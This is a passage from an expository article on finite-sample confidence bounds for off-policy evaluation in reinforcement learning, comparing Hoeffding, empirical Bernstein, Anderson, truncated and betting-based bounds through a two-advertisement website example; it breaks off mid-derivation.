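# Finite-Sample Bounds for Off-Policy Evaluation: How the Amount of Data Sets the Width of a Safety Guarantee

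## Judging a new policy from another policy's records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new decision rule would perform, using only records collected under a different rule. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and their rewards. It is useful when testing the new rule would be expensive or dangerous, as in online marketing or medicine. An estimate alone is a weak basis for a decision in these settings because it can be badly wrong. A finite-sample bound adds a guarantee by giving a number that lies at or below the new rule's true performance, with a stated confidence, for the amount of data actually available. How far the bound falls below the estimate depends on how many records there are, how long each one is, and how much the two rules differ.

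### A website with two advertisements

In *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh (2015) worked with a bank's website that showed each visitor one of several offers. They treated all of a person's visits as a single unit, because the offer a person sees today can affect whether they return and click later. Suppose, for simplicity, that the site has only two offers, A and B.

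A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, or *state*. Here the state is whatever the site has stored about the visitor, and the action is the choice of A or B. So far the site has run a *behaviour policy*, β, that picks A or B by a fair coin flip. Someone now proposes a *target policy*, π, that shows A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000), a founding paper of the subject, used this same pair of policies in a test on 100 randomly built decision problems.

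A *trajectory* is one visitor's complete record of states, actions and rewards, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in it. Theocharous and colleagues set H to 20 because few of the bank's visitors came more than 20 times. The *return*, G, is a trajectory's total reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With one point per click, G is the number of clicks divided by H. The *value* of a policy, v(π), is its expected return. The goal is to estimate v(π) from the site's n trajectories, all of which were collected under β.

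### Reweighting the records

Compared with what π would produce, the records contain too few visitors who mostly saw A and too many who mostly saw B. Importance sampling, an old technique from statistics, corrects the mix by giving each trajectory a weight. Under the target policy, a trajectory τ has probability

$$P_\pi(\tau) = d(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

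where d is the probability of the first state and p is the probability that the environment answers an action with a particular reward and next state. Nobody knows d or p, since they describe how people behave. But neither depends on which policy picks the advertisements, so the same factors appear in P_β(τ) and drop out of the ratio:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\beta(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

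This ratio is the *importance weight*. Thomas (2015) proved in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the cancellation still holds when the site sees only part of the visitor's true state, as long as both policies base their choices on what the site sees. In the example, each A multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each B multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After three visits, the weight is 1.6³ = 4.096 for a visitor who always saw A and 0.4³ = 0.064 for one who always saw B.

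A trajectory's return times its weight is its *importance-weighted return*. Its expectation under the behaviour policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[wG] = \sum_\tau P_\beta(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\beta(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = v(\pi),$$

so the average of n such numbers is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value, whatever n is. Putting G = 1 in the same line shows that the weights themselves average exactly 1. Unbiasedness concerns the mean over repeated data sets, and it leaves plenty of room for individual records to be far off. With three visits, half of all records carry a weight of 0.256 or less, while one in eight carries 4.096.

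The derivation assumes conditions that a real system may not meet. The evaluator has to know the probability that β gave each recorded action, which is easy when software chose the actions at random and much harder when doctors chose them. The data must also have *support*, meaning that every action the target policy may take had some chance of occurring under the behaviour policy. Thomas showed that, because returns are never negative, missing support can only lower the expected importance-weighted return, so a lower bound built on it stays valid but becomes pessimistic.

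The guarantee also assumes that next month's visitors will respond as the visitors in the records did, and no amount of past data can establish that. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) states that its guarantees become approximate when this assumption fails, and notes that advertising firms commonly retrain their policies every day because behaviour drifts.

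The target policy also must not be derived from the trajectories used to evaluate it. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a condition for unbiasedness. If an analyst tests two candidate policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one wrongly passes can reach 10%, and searching over thousands of candidates raises the risk much further. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the trajectories to search for a candidate and the rest to test it once.

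### Three ways to average

The plain *whole-trajectory* estimate, with w_i and G_i for the weight and return of trajectory i, is

$$\hat v_{\text{whole}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i.$$

It is wasteful. A click on the first visit cannot depend on which advertisement the visitor saw on the third, yet the third choice still multiplies that click's weight. Precup and colleagues removed the waste with the *per-decision* estimate, which weights each reward only by the choices up to and including its own step:

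$$\hat v_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_{i,1:t}\, r_{i,t}, \qquad w_{i,1:t} = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{\beta(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}.$$

A visitor who saw A, B, B and clicked only the first time has a return of 1/3. The whole-trajectory method multiplies that return by 0.256, giving 0.085, while the per-decision method multiplies it by 1.6, giving 0.533. Both methods are unbiased because the later factors average 1, but in the whole-trajectory method those factors add noise and no information. If all the reward arrives at the last step, the two methods give the same result.

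The *weighted*, or self-normalised, estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

$$\hat v_{\text{wtd}} = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i G_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}.$$

The weighted estimate always stays between 0 and 1, and one enormous weight does less harm because it also appears in the denominator. However, the estimate is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is G_1, which estimates the *behaviour* policy's value. As n grows, the average weight approaches 1 and the bias fades, so the estimate converges to v(π), which makes it consistent. This holds only with support, meaning that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. Suppose each visitor comes once, nobody clicks on A, everybody clicks on B, and the site has only shown B. A target policy that splits evenly between them has value 0.5. Every record has weight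 0.5 and return 1, so the weighted estimate is 1 however many records there are, whereas the whole-trajectory estimate is 0.5.

Precup and colleagues combined the two refinements by dividing the per-decision sum by the total of all the weights at all steps, and described the result as consistent. Thomas found that it is not. When the two policies are identical and rewards count equally at every step, it converges to the true value divided by H. The solution is to divide the weighted rewards at each step t by the sum of the weights at that step. Jiang and Li describe this step-wise version as the most practical point estimator of the family. Unbiased estimates are still better for exact guarantees, because the standard theorems bound the distance between a sample average and its expectation, and a biased estimate's expectation differs from the true value.

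### The lower confidence bound and the decision it serves

A *lower confidence bound* is a number L(D), computed from the data D, that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(L(D) \le v(\pi)\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where δ is the tolerated chance of error, often 0.05. The distance from the estimate down to L(D) is the *width*. In this formula the data are random and v(π) is a fixed number. Thomas reports that audiences often misread the point. If an analyst computes a bound of 0.8 from the site's records, it is wrong to add that the new policy's value is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95; the value either is or is not that high. The 95% describes the procedure, which would give a correct bound in at least 95% of repeated data sets.

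The bound can be used to decide whether to deploy the target policy, with deployment allowed only if L(D) exceeds the value of the current policy. Thomas and colleagues built a version of this rule into a learning algorithm. The user picks a baseline and a δ, and the algorithm returns either a new policy whose bound reaches the baseline or a message that it found no solution. The chance of releasing a policy worse than the baseline is at most δ. For the website, the natural baseline is v(β), which the site can estimate from the plain average of its own returns. If that average is uncertain, the comparison must also allow for its error.

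The rule protects only against approving a policy that is worse than the current one. A policy passes when its estimated advantage over the current one is larger than the width, so a wide bound blocks good and bad policies alike, and a refusal is not evidence that the new policy is worse. A procedure that always returned L(D) = 0 would satisfy the definition but never approve anything. Validity is therefore easy to achieve, and the practical question is how much data it takes to make the width smaller than the new policy's improvement.

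### Which theorems give a usable number

Guarantees differ in how useful they are to a site operator, and many state only a rate of convergence. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of results on learning near-optimal policies, fits most of them into one template, in which the required number of episodes grows as log(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the accuracy, times a power of the horizon and factors for the complexity of the problem and the match between data and policy. Halving ε therefore takes roughly four times the data. But the template omits logarithmic factors and leaves the power of the horizon open, so an operator can't use it to determine whether 10,000 trajectories are enough for a particular website. Thomas and colleagues had a similar problem with conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm whose analysis gives the number of trajectories only up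 to an unstated constant. On their small test problem, the algorithm needed more trajectories than their plots could show before it changed the policy at all.

In other theorems, every term is written out, but some terms are properties of the environment that nobody has measured. Thomas discusses a 2015 result of this type by Liu and colleagues, on a method that learns a value for every state. The bound includes the error of the best approximation possible within the chosen class of functions, which can't be calculated without knowing the true values. The bound is valid for finite samples, but the operator can't calculate it. Replacing the unknown terms with estimates gives a number but loses the guarantee. Bounding each unknown term from data would preserve the guarantee, but the separate allowances for error add up and make the result very conservative.

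Deciding whether to deploy a policy requires a bound that can be computed from only δ, n, the logged action probabilities and the recorded rewards. Thomas divides such bounds into exact ones, whose error rate is at most δ at any sample size, and approximate ones, which treat the average as normally distributed or resample the data to imitate its distribution. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) notes that approximate bounds may be less conservative but have looser guarantees.

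### The on-policy benchmark

The natural yardstick for all such bounds is what the same guarantee would cost if the site could simply run the target policy. Every weight is then 1 and the estimate is an ordinary average of returns between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, in the one-sided form that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, use, gives the width

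$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A width of 0.05 at δ = 0.05 requires n = ln(20)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 600 trajectories. A two-sided bound, which also limits how far the true value can lie above the estimate, requires about 740. Halving the width quadruples the number of trajectories required.

Whether 0.05 is narrow enough depends on the problem. Thomas and colleagues also tested their method on an advertising simulator fitted to data from a large company's website, with two classes of advertisement and a horizon of 20. Clicks were rare, with the old policy earning about 0.0765 per visitor and the new one about 0.086. That is a difference of less than 0.0005 when returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1. For a width that small, Hoeffding's inequality requires more than six million trajectories, even when they come from the target policy. The bound is loose here because it uses only the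 range of the returns and doesn't account for how little they vary.

Off-policy data carry less information per trajectory, and the usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\text{mean of } w^2}.$$

The approximation holds because the weights average 1, which makes the numerator about n². The effective sample size ranges from n, when all the weights are equal, to about 1, when one weight is much larger than the rest. In the example, the squared weight averages (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36 per visit, or 1.36³ ≈ 2.5 over three visits. About 1,500 recorded trajectories are therefore needed to match the benchmark's 600, and the number needed grows quickly with the horizon.

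Effective sample size is a rule of thumb and provides no guarantee. It ignores the returns, and it can be too high when the sample lacks the largest weights. Suppose a small sample includes no visitor who saw A three times. The largest weight is then missing, so the remaining weights are more even, and the formula gives an effective sample size of roughly 65% of n when the correct figure is 40%. A theorem has to allow for weights that are absent from the sample. Hoeffding's inequality does so crudely, by multiplying the width by the largest possible importance-weighted return. In the example that return is 4.096, which raises the number of trajectories required from 600 to about 10,000, well above the 1,500 that the effective sample size suggests.

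## Concentration inequalities for importance-weighted returns

Hoeffding's inequality, which raised the requirement in the three-visit example from 600 trajectories to 10,000, is the simplest of four exact bounds for importance-weighted returns. Let X_i = w_iG_i be the importance-weighted return of trajectory i, X̄ the average over all n trajectories, and b the largest possible value of any X_i. The X_i are independent, never negative, and have expectation v(π). Usually most are close to zero and a few are very large.

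*Concentration inequalities* limit how far an average like X̄ can be from its expectation. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that for importance sampling they generally depend on either the largest possible weight or the average squared weight. Hoeffding's inequality belongs to the first group and Bernstein's to the second. Anderson's bound uses the sorted sample instead, and the truncated bound caps large values.

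### Hoeffding's inequality and the largest possible value

With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$v(\pi) \ge \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The width shrinks as b/√n and, as in the on-policy case, takes no account of how much the values vary.

The bound therefore depends on b, a worst-case limit on the importance-weighted return. Without special knowledge of the environment, the evaluator has to find the largest ratio π(a|s)/β(a|s) in any situation and assume that it recurs at every step of a trajectory with a return of 1, so b is that ratio raised to the power H. Thomas and colleagues calculated b for mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to get out of a valley. With a horizon of 20, b was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, but the largest importance-weighted return among 100,000 simulated trajectories was about 316.

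A rare situation can make b large even when there is only one decision. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. If the target policy treats everyone, a treated patient usually has a weight of 5, but b is 1,000. For a width of 0.05 at δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 600 million patients, compared with 15,000 if b were 5.

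### Using the variance instead

If the X_i rarely come near b, their variance is far below the worst case that Hoeffding's inequality allows for. Bennett's inequality takes advantage of this by using the true variance σ²:

$$v(\pi) \ge \bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{b\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

Here b appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n. The difficulty is that the evaluator doesn't know σ². Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced it with the sample variance,

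$$V = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}(X_i - X_j)^2,$$

and proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$v(\pi) \ge \bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

This is the *empirical Bernstein* bound. The constant 7/3 comes from the proof. The bound can fail if the average strays further than is likely given the true variance, or if the sample variance is too small. Maurer and Pontil allot a probability of δ/2 to each, which is why ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ). They show that, except with probability δ/2, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by at most b√(2 ln(2/δ)/(n−1)). Putting this larger standard deviation into Bennett's inequality adds at most 2b ln(2/δ)/(n−1) to the width. The last term of Bennett's inequality already has a coefficient of 1/3, which brings the total to 7/3, so six-sevenths of the term containing b comes from having to estimate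 the variance.

Take b = 100, n = 10,000, a variance of 5 and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's width is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{20{,}000}} \approx 1.22.$$

A policy's value lies between 0 and 1, so subtracting 1.22 from any plausible estimate gives a negative number, which says nothing about the policy. The empirical Bernstein width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 5\times \ln 40}{10{,}000}} + \frac{7\times 100\times \ln 40}{3\times 9{,}999} \approx 0.061 + 0.086 \approx 0.147.$$

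An average of 0.5 would now give a lower bound of about 0.35. The term with b remains the larger of the two until n reaches about 20,000. An evaluator who knew the variance was 5 could use Bennett's inequality to get a width of 0.065.

Hoeffding's inequality occasionally gives a narrower bound than the empirical Bernstein inequality. For values between 0 and 1 with no variation in the sample, it is narrower at δ = 0.05 until n reaches 52, because the 7/3 term in the empirical Bernstein bound is large in small samples. In large samples, Hoeffding's is narrower only when the variance is close to its maximum. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) compares the two-sided 95% intervals and finds that the empirical Bernstein interval is narrower once n is large enough, provided the standard deviation is below 0.458, out of a maximum of 0.5.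 In the worked case, the standard deviation is about 0.022 on that scale.

Both inequalities require independent trajectories but not identically distributed ones, so they apply to data from several behaviour policies. Hoeffding's inequality can use a separate maximum for each trajectory, while the empirical Bernstein bound uses the largest maximum for all of them. Thomas gives an example with 100 values, one with a maximum of 100 and the rest with a maximum of 0.1. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's width is about 1.2, whereas the 7/3 term of the empirical Bernstein bound alone is 8.7. (The thesis gives Hoeffding's width as 0.01, apparently because of an extra division by n, but the ordering is the same.) One old policy that differs sharply from the target can therefore make the empirical Bernstein bound much looser, even if that policy supplied only a few of the trajectories.

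### Anderson's bound and the sorted sample

Anderson's bound, published in 1969, uses every value in the sample and doesn't involve b. It rests on a theorem about the distribution function F(x), the probability that X_i is at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with a constant that Massart found in 1990, limits the gap between F(x) and the fraction of the sample that is at most x. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

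$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at every x simultaneously. The true distribution must then lie within a band of height ε on either side of the sample's own. Among the distributions in that band, the one with the lowest mean takes a share ε of the probability from the top of the sample and moves it to zero. Sort the values so that z_1 ≤ … ≤ z_n, and set z_0 = 0. The bound is

$$v(\pi) \ge z_n - \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\min\{1,\ i/n+\varepsilon\}.$$

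The formula replaces the top share ε of the sample with zeros and takes the average. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 1.36%, so roughly the 136 largest values become zeros. The width is at most ε times the largest observed value, which for mountain car is 316, rather than ε times the largest possible value, 2.5 billion.

Anderson's two-sided interval is never wider than Hoeffding's, according to *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021). Either Anderson's bound or the empirical Bernstein bound can be tighter, depending on the data. Anderson's tends to be looser when the data have no long tail, because its confidence band around the empirical distribution function has the same height everywhere, even though a sample estimates that function much more precisely at the extremes than in the middle.

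The bound also requires identically distributed data, so all the trajectories must come from a single behaviour policy. If the website had switched from a fair coin to a 70/30 split halfway through the year, the theorem would not cover the combined records.

### Deriving the truncated bound

Thomas and colleagues wanted a bound that does not depend on b, like Anderson's, but keeps the general tightness of the empirical Bernstein bound and accepts data from several behaviour policies. They used *truncation*, which replaces every importance-weighted return above a threshold c with c.

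1. Fix a threshold c > 0 without using the data, and let Y_i = min(X_i, c).
2. Since Y_i is never larger than X_i, its expectation is at most v(π). Any number that lies below the expectation of Y_i therefore also lies below v(π).
3. Divide by c, so that Z_i = Y_i/c lies between 0 and 1. Maurer and Pontil stated their theorem as an upper bound on an expectation, so apply it to 1 − Z_i, which also lies between 0 and 1 and has the same variance. The result is a lower bound on the expectation of Z_i.
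4. Multiply by c to return to the original scale.

With Ȳ and V_Y for the average and sample variance of the capped values, the result is

$$v(\pi) \ge \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2V_Y\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

This is the empirical Bernstein bound with c in place of b, and the two coincide if no value can exceed c. The full theorem allows each trajectory its own threshold c_i. With Z_i = Y_i/c_i, and Z̄ and V_Z for their average and sample variance, it becomes

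$$v(\pi) \ge \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/c_i}\left[\bar Z - \sqrt{\frac{2V_Z\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\right].$$

The factor in front is the harmonic mean of the thresholds. This version works for mixed data because the expectation of every Y_i is at most v(π), whichever behaviour policy produced the trajectory. In practice Thomas and colleagues use one threshold throughout.

### Choosing the threshold

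A lower threshold shrinks the last term of the bound but also lowers Ȳ, by an amount that depends on the shape of the tail and can't be determined from the variance alone. Two cases, still with b = 100, show this. In the first, *frequent tens*, X_i is 10 in 5.3% of trajectories and 0 in the rest. The mean is 0.53, the variance is about 5, and a threshold of 10 removes nothing. In the second, *rare hundreds*, X_i is 100 in one trajectory out of 2,000 and 0 in the rest. The variance is again about 5, but the mean is 0.05, and a threshold of 20 reduces the mean to 0.01.

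Raising the threshold c by a small amount ε raises the expectation of Y_i by ε times the probability that X_i exceeds c. It also raises the last term by ε times 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1)), which is about 8.6/n at δ = 0.05. A higher threshold therefore stops being worthwhile once fewer than about nine of the n trajectories are expected to exceed it, and the variance term pushes the best threshold lower still. The best threshold grows with n. For the 100,000 mountain-car trajectories, Thomas and colleagues found that it was around 100.

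If the evaluator tries many thresholds c on the data and keeps the one that gives the highest bound, the choice favours thresholds whose bounds happened to come out too high, and the error rate can exceed δ. The proof also no longer holds, because it requires the Z_i to be independent. When c depends on the data, one large X_j can change c and therefore every other Z_i.

Thomas and colleagues therefore choose c using a separate 1/20 of the trajectories. For each candidate c, they calculate the average and variance of the capped values in this set and put them into the formula, with n set to the number of remaining trajectories. This predicts the bound that the remaining 19/20 would give. They choose the c with the highest predicted bound, never letting c fall below 1, and apply the theorem once to the remaining data.

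Setting aside 1/20 of the data widens the variance term by about 2.6%. In the thesis, Thomas sets aside 1/5, which widens it by about 12%. The smaller share makes the choice of threshold noisier. For example, if nine trajectories in the whole data set exceed the ideal threshold, a random twentieth will often contain none of them. A poor choice makes the bound wider than necessary but can't make it invalid. Thomas and colleagues call their scheme ad hoc and suggest that a better one would adapt the share to the data.

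Thomas compares this method with a 2013 method by Bottou and colleagues that does not split the data. The 2013 method uses the fifth-largest weight in the data as the threshold and sets the weights at or above it to zero. It then applies the empirical Bernstein bound as if the threshold had been fixed in advance, so its guarantee is only approximate. Setting large weights to zero also lowers the mean more than capping them does.

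The four exact bounds give the following widths for frequent tens, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The truncated bound uses the 9,500 trajectories left after the split.

| Bound | Requirement | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Known b | 1.22 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Known b | 0.147 |
| Anderson | A single behaviour policy | 0.136 |
| Truncated, c = 10 | Separate data for choosing c | 0.071 |

For rare hundreds, none of the four methods gives a lower bound above zero on a typical data set of this size. Such a data set contains about five non-zero values. Anderson's bound replaces all of them with zeros, and the empirical Bernstein width is nearly three times the mean. Truncation doesn't help, because almost all of the policy's estimated value comes from the trajectories it would cap.

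### A newer alternative based on betting

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) introduced confidence intervals that adapt to both the variance and the asymmetry of the data. Shekhar and Ramdas proved that these are strictly narrower than Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein intervals in large samples. Waudby-Smith and colleagues applied the approach to importance-weighted rewards.

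For each candidate value m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, record by record, that X_i will exceed m. After n records the gambler's wealth is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)\big),$$

where the stake λ_i may depend on earlier records and lies between 0 and 1/m, so that the wealth never becomes negative. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The lower confidence bound is the smallest m for which the wealth stays below 1/δ. The calculation doesn't require b, since the X_i only have to be non-negative. Waudby-Smith and colleagues work with single decisions, but the same argument holds for independent whole trajectories.

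Their version also stays valid if the evaluator recalculates it after every new record. The four older bounds hold only for an n fixed in advance. If a site computes one of these older bounds, finds it just short of the baseline, and tries again after collecting another month of data, it runs the same added risk as a site that tests two policies.

### Why truncation works in one direction only

Capping importance-weighted returns can only lower their mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. But an upper bound on the capped mean may still be below the true mean, so capping can't give an upper bound on the true mean.

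This matters when the evaluator is estimating a rate of harm. Suppose a trajectory scores 1 if it ends in harm and 0 otherwise, and the evaluator wants to show that the new policy's harm rate is low. With the rare-hundreds distribution, the true rate is 5%. After truncation at 20, the average of the capped values and the upper bound calculated from them both approach 1% as the data accumulate, so the evaluator would guarantee, with apparent confidence, a harm rate about one-fifth of the true one.

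To bound harm from above, the evaluator scores each trajectory as one minus harm, weights these scores, and calculates a truncated lower bound L on the rate of harmless trajectories. The upper bound on harm is then 1 − L. Waudby-Smith and colleagues call this the "mirroring trick" and trace its use in off-policy evaluation to Thomas and colleagues. Thomas adds that the subtraction has to come before the weighting. The product w(1 − harm) has a long upper tail that truncation can cut. Subtracting after weighting gives b − w × harm for a constant b, which is close to b for most trajectories, so a threshold far below b would remove most of the mean.

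Capping and rescaling assume that returns are never negative. When rewards can be negative, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises first using a known lower limit on the return to shift and rescale it, then converting the bound back.

Recasting harm can make the bound much looser when b is small. Suppose that in the three-visit example, where b is 4.096, none of 10,000 records shows harm. The untruncated empirical Bernstein bound works in both directions when b is known, so the evaluator can apply it directly to the weighted harms and get an upper bound of 0.35% on the harm rate. The recast version gives about 3.7%, because harmless trajectories have unequal weights and the variance from those weights remains even if harm never occurs. At 20 visits, though, b is about 12,000 and the direct upper bound is about 10, which is useless for a rate that can't exceed 1.

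### What happens when support is missing

The direct bound on harm has a more serious weakness: it relies on support. When support is missing, the expected importance-weighted return falls short of v(π) by the value of the trajectories that the behaviour policy could never produce:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[wG] = \sum_{\tau:\,P_\beta(\tau)>0} P_\pi(\tau)G(\tau) = v(\pi) - \sum_{\tau:\,P_\beta(\tau)=0}P_\pi(\tau)G(\tau) \le v(\pi).$$

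The proof of the truncated bound only requires the expectation of each X_i to be *at most* v(π), so the lower bound remains valid. Missing support lowers the expectation by at most the probability that the target policy produces an unsupported trajectory. If 10% of its trajectories include an action that the behaviour policy never took, the expectation falls by at most 0.1.

Scoring harm directly treats trajectories missing from the data as harmless. The upper bound on harm could then be close to zero even if a new policy did all its damage through an action nobody has tried. Scoring one minus harm instead counts the missing trajectories as harmful, because they add nothing to the harmless share. The upper bound is then too high rather than too low, which is the safer error.

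### Student's t and the bootstrap

Approximate bounds are narrower than exact ones because each adds an assumption. The one-sided Student's t bound assumes that X̄ has a normal distribution:

$$v(\pi) \ge \bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}},$$

where t is a percentile of the t distribution, about 1.645 for a large sample at δ = 0.05. In the worked case the width is 0.037, a quarter of the empirical Bernstein width and about half of the truncated one.

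The central limit theorem justifies treating the sample mean as normally distributed as n grows, but it doesn't give an n at which this approximation becomes accurate. Textbooks often suggest 30. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* uses the log-normal, a heavily skewed distribution, to show that 30 can be far too few and that even much larger thresholds can fail.

The direction of the error also matters for importance-weighted returns. A sample that happens to miss the large values underestimates both the mean and the variance. The low average makes a lower bound cautious, but it pulls an upper bound down, and the small variance leaves too little margin to compensate. For rare hundreds with n = 10,000, a 95% lower bound from Student's t exceeds the true mean in about 1.4% of data sets, well within the permitted 5%, while a 95% upper bound falls below the true mean in about 12%.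 Thomas and colleagues likewise describe the t bound as often too conservative for returns with heavy upper tails, but warn that this is not guaranteed. An evaluator who uses the t bound to certify a low harm rate, without recasting, is relying on the upper bound, which is the less reliable of the two.

The *bootstrap* estimates the distribution of the average from the data. The computer draws n values at random from the sample, with replacement, and records their average. It repeats this many times (Thomas and colleagues use 2,000) and takes the lower bound from the low end of the resulting averages. Their version, BCa, corrects for bias by finding the share of resampled averages that fall below the original average, and for skew by leaving out each value in turn and measuring how the average changes.

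The bootstrap also assumes that resampling from the data imitates sampling from the real process. This assumption fails for values missing from the data. If no trajectory in the sample has a weight of 100, no resample will contain one, so the bootstrap gives such trajectories zero probability. Thomas points out that medical researchers commonly use the BCa bootstrap, which is some evidence that it is reliable in serious applications. That evidence is weaker for importance-weighted returns, because a few trajectories can account for most of the total.

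The bootstrap works for statistics other than a plain average, including the weighted estimates, which the exact bounds here can't handle. Thomas recommends combining the bootstrap with weighted estimates when an approximate guarantee is acceptable. However, a weighted estimate leans towards the behaviour policy's value when data are few, so Thomas cautions that the result may be a lower bound only on the larger of the new policy's value and the behaviour policy's value. Such a bound can fail to reveal that the new policy is worse than the behaviour policy.

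### Safe and semi-safe algorithms

In the policy-improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues call a learning algorithm *safe* if its probability of proposing a policy worse than the baseline is at most δ, however the user sets its tuning parameters. This guarantee may assume only that the environment is a Markov decision process, possibly with partly hidden state, whose rules don't change over time. An algorithm is *semi-safe* if its guarantee also requires one false but reasonable assumption, such as that the average is normally distributed. Their algorithm is safe with the truncated bound and semi-safe with Student's t or BCa.

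One defense of semi-safe methods is that drift in a real environment makes even the exact bound approximate, and that with many trajectories, assuming normality may introduce less error than drift does. This is a fair argument for a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors and moderate importance weights. It is much weaker when a handful of trajectories carry most of the total weight, because the average may then be far from normal however large n is. A semi-safe guarantee in a changing environment is also subject to both errors, since drift does not cancel the error from assuming normality.

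## Bounds that avoid the largest possible weight

Truncation removes the largest possible value b from the bound, but the evaluator has to set data aside to choose a threshold. Several later bounds depend on the mean squared weight instead,

$$M = \mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2].$$

In the website example with three visits, M is about 2.5 and the largest weight is about 4.1, so replacing the largest weight with M changes little. With 20 visits, M is about 470 and the largest weight is about 12,000. Dividing n by M also gives the effective sample size.

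### Bounds from the mean squared weight

In *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) express M through the *Rényi divergence* of order 2, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence equals ln M, so it is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. Because returns never exceed 1, the variance of the average X̄ is at most M/n.

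To get from a variance to a bound, they use Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's inequality that assumes only a finite variance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$v(\pi) \ge \bar X - \sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)M}{\delta n}}.$$

This bound holds even if the weights have no maximum, which is common with continuous actions. Suppose the behaviour policy draws a drug dose from a normal distribution, and the target policy uses the same mean with a wider spread. The ratio of the two densities then grows without limit in the tails, but M stays finite as long as the target's variance is less than twice the behaviour policy's. (The paper prints this condition as σ_P < 2σ_Q, which is too lenient if σ means a standard deviation.)

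The drawback is that this width grows as 1/√δ, whereas Hoeffding's grows only as √ln(1/δ). Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence at the same width takes 2.3 times as much data with Hoeffding's inequality and 53 times as much with Cantelli's.

### Rare trajectories with very large weights

A better proof would not remove the 1/√δ, because for some pairs of distributions the plain importance-weighted average does err by that much with probability δ. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021) proved this in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*.

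A simplified version of their construction shows why. Let n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and suppose one rare kind of trajectory has probability 5 in a million under the behaviour policy and weight 548, while every other trajectory has a weight just below 1. M is then about 2.5. Around 95% of data sets contain no rare trajectory. In the other 5%, a single rare trajectory with a return of 1 adds 548/10,000, or about 0.055, to the estimate, although such trajectories contribute only 0.0027 to the true value. In general, a kind of trajectory that appears in a share δ of data sets has probability about δ/n. For a given M, its weight can be about √(nM/δ), and dividing by n gives an error of about √(M/(δn)), the same order as Cantelli's width.

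Capping the weights at a suitable level c restores the logarithm. Capping lowers the mean by at most M/c, and Bernstein's inequality, which has the same form as Bennett's, limits the random error of the capped average to

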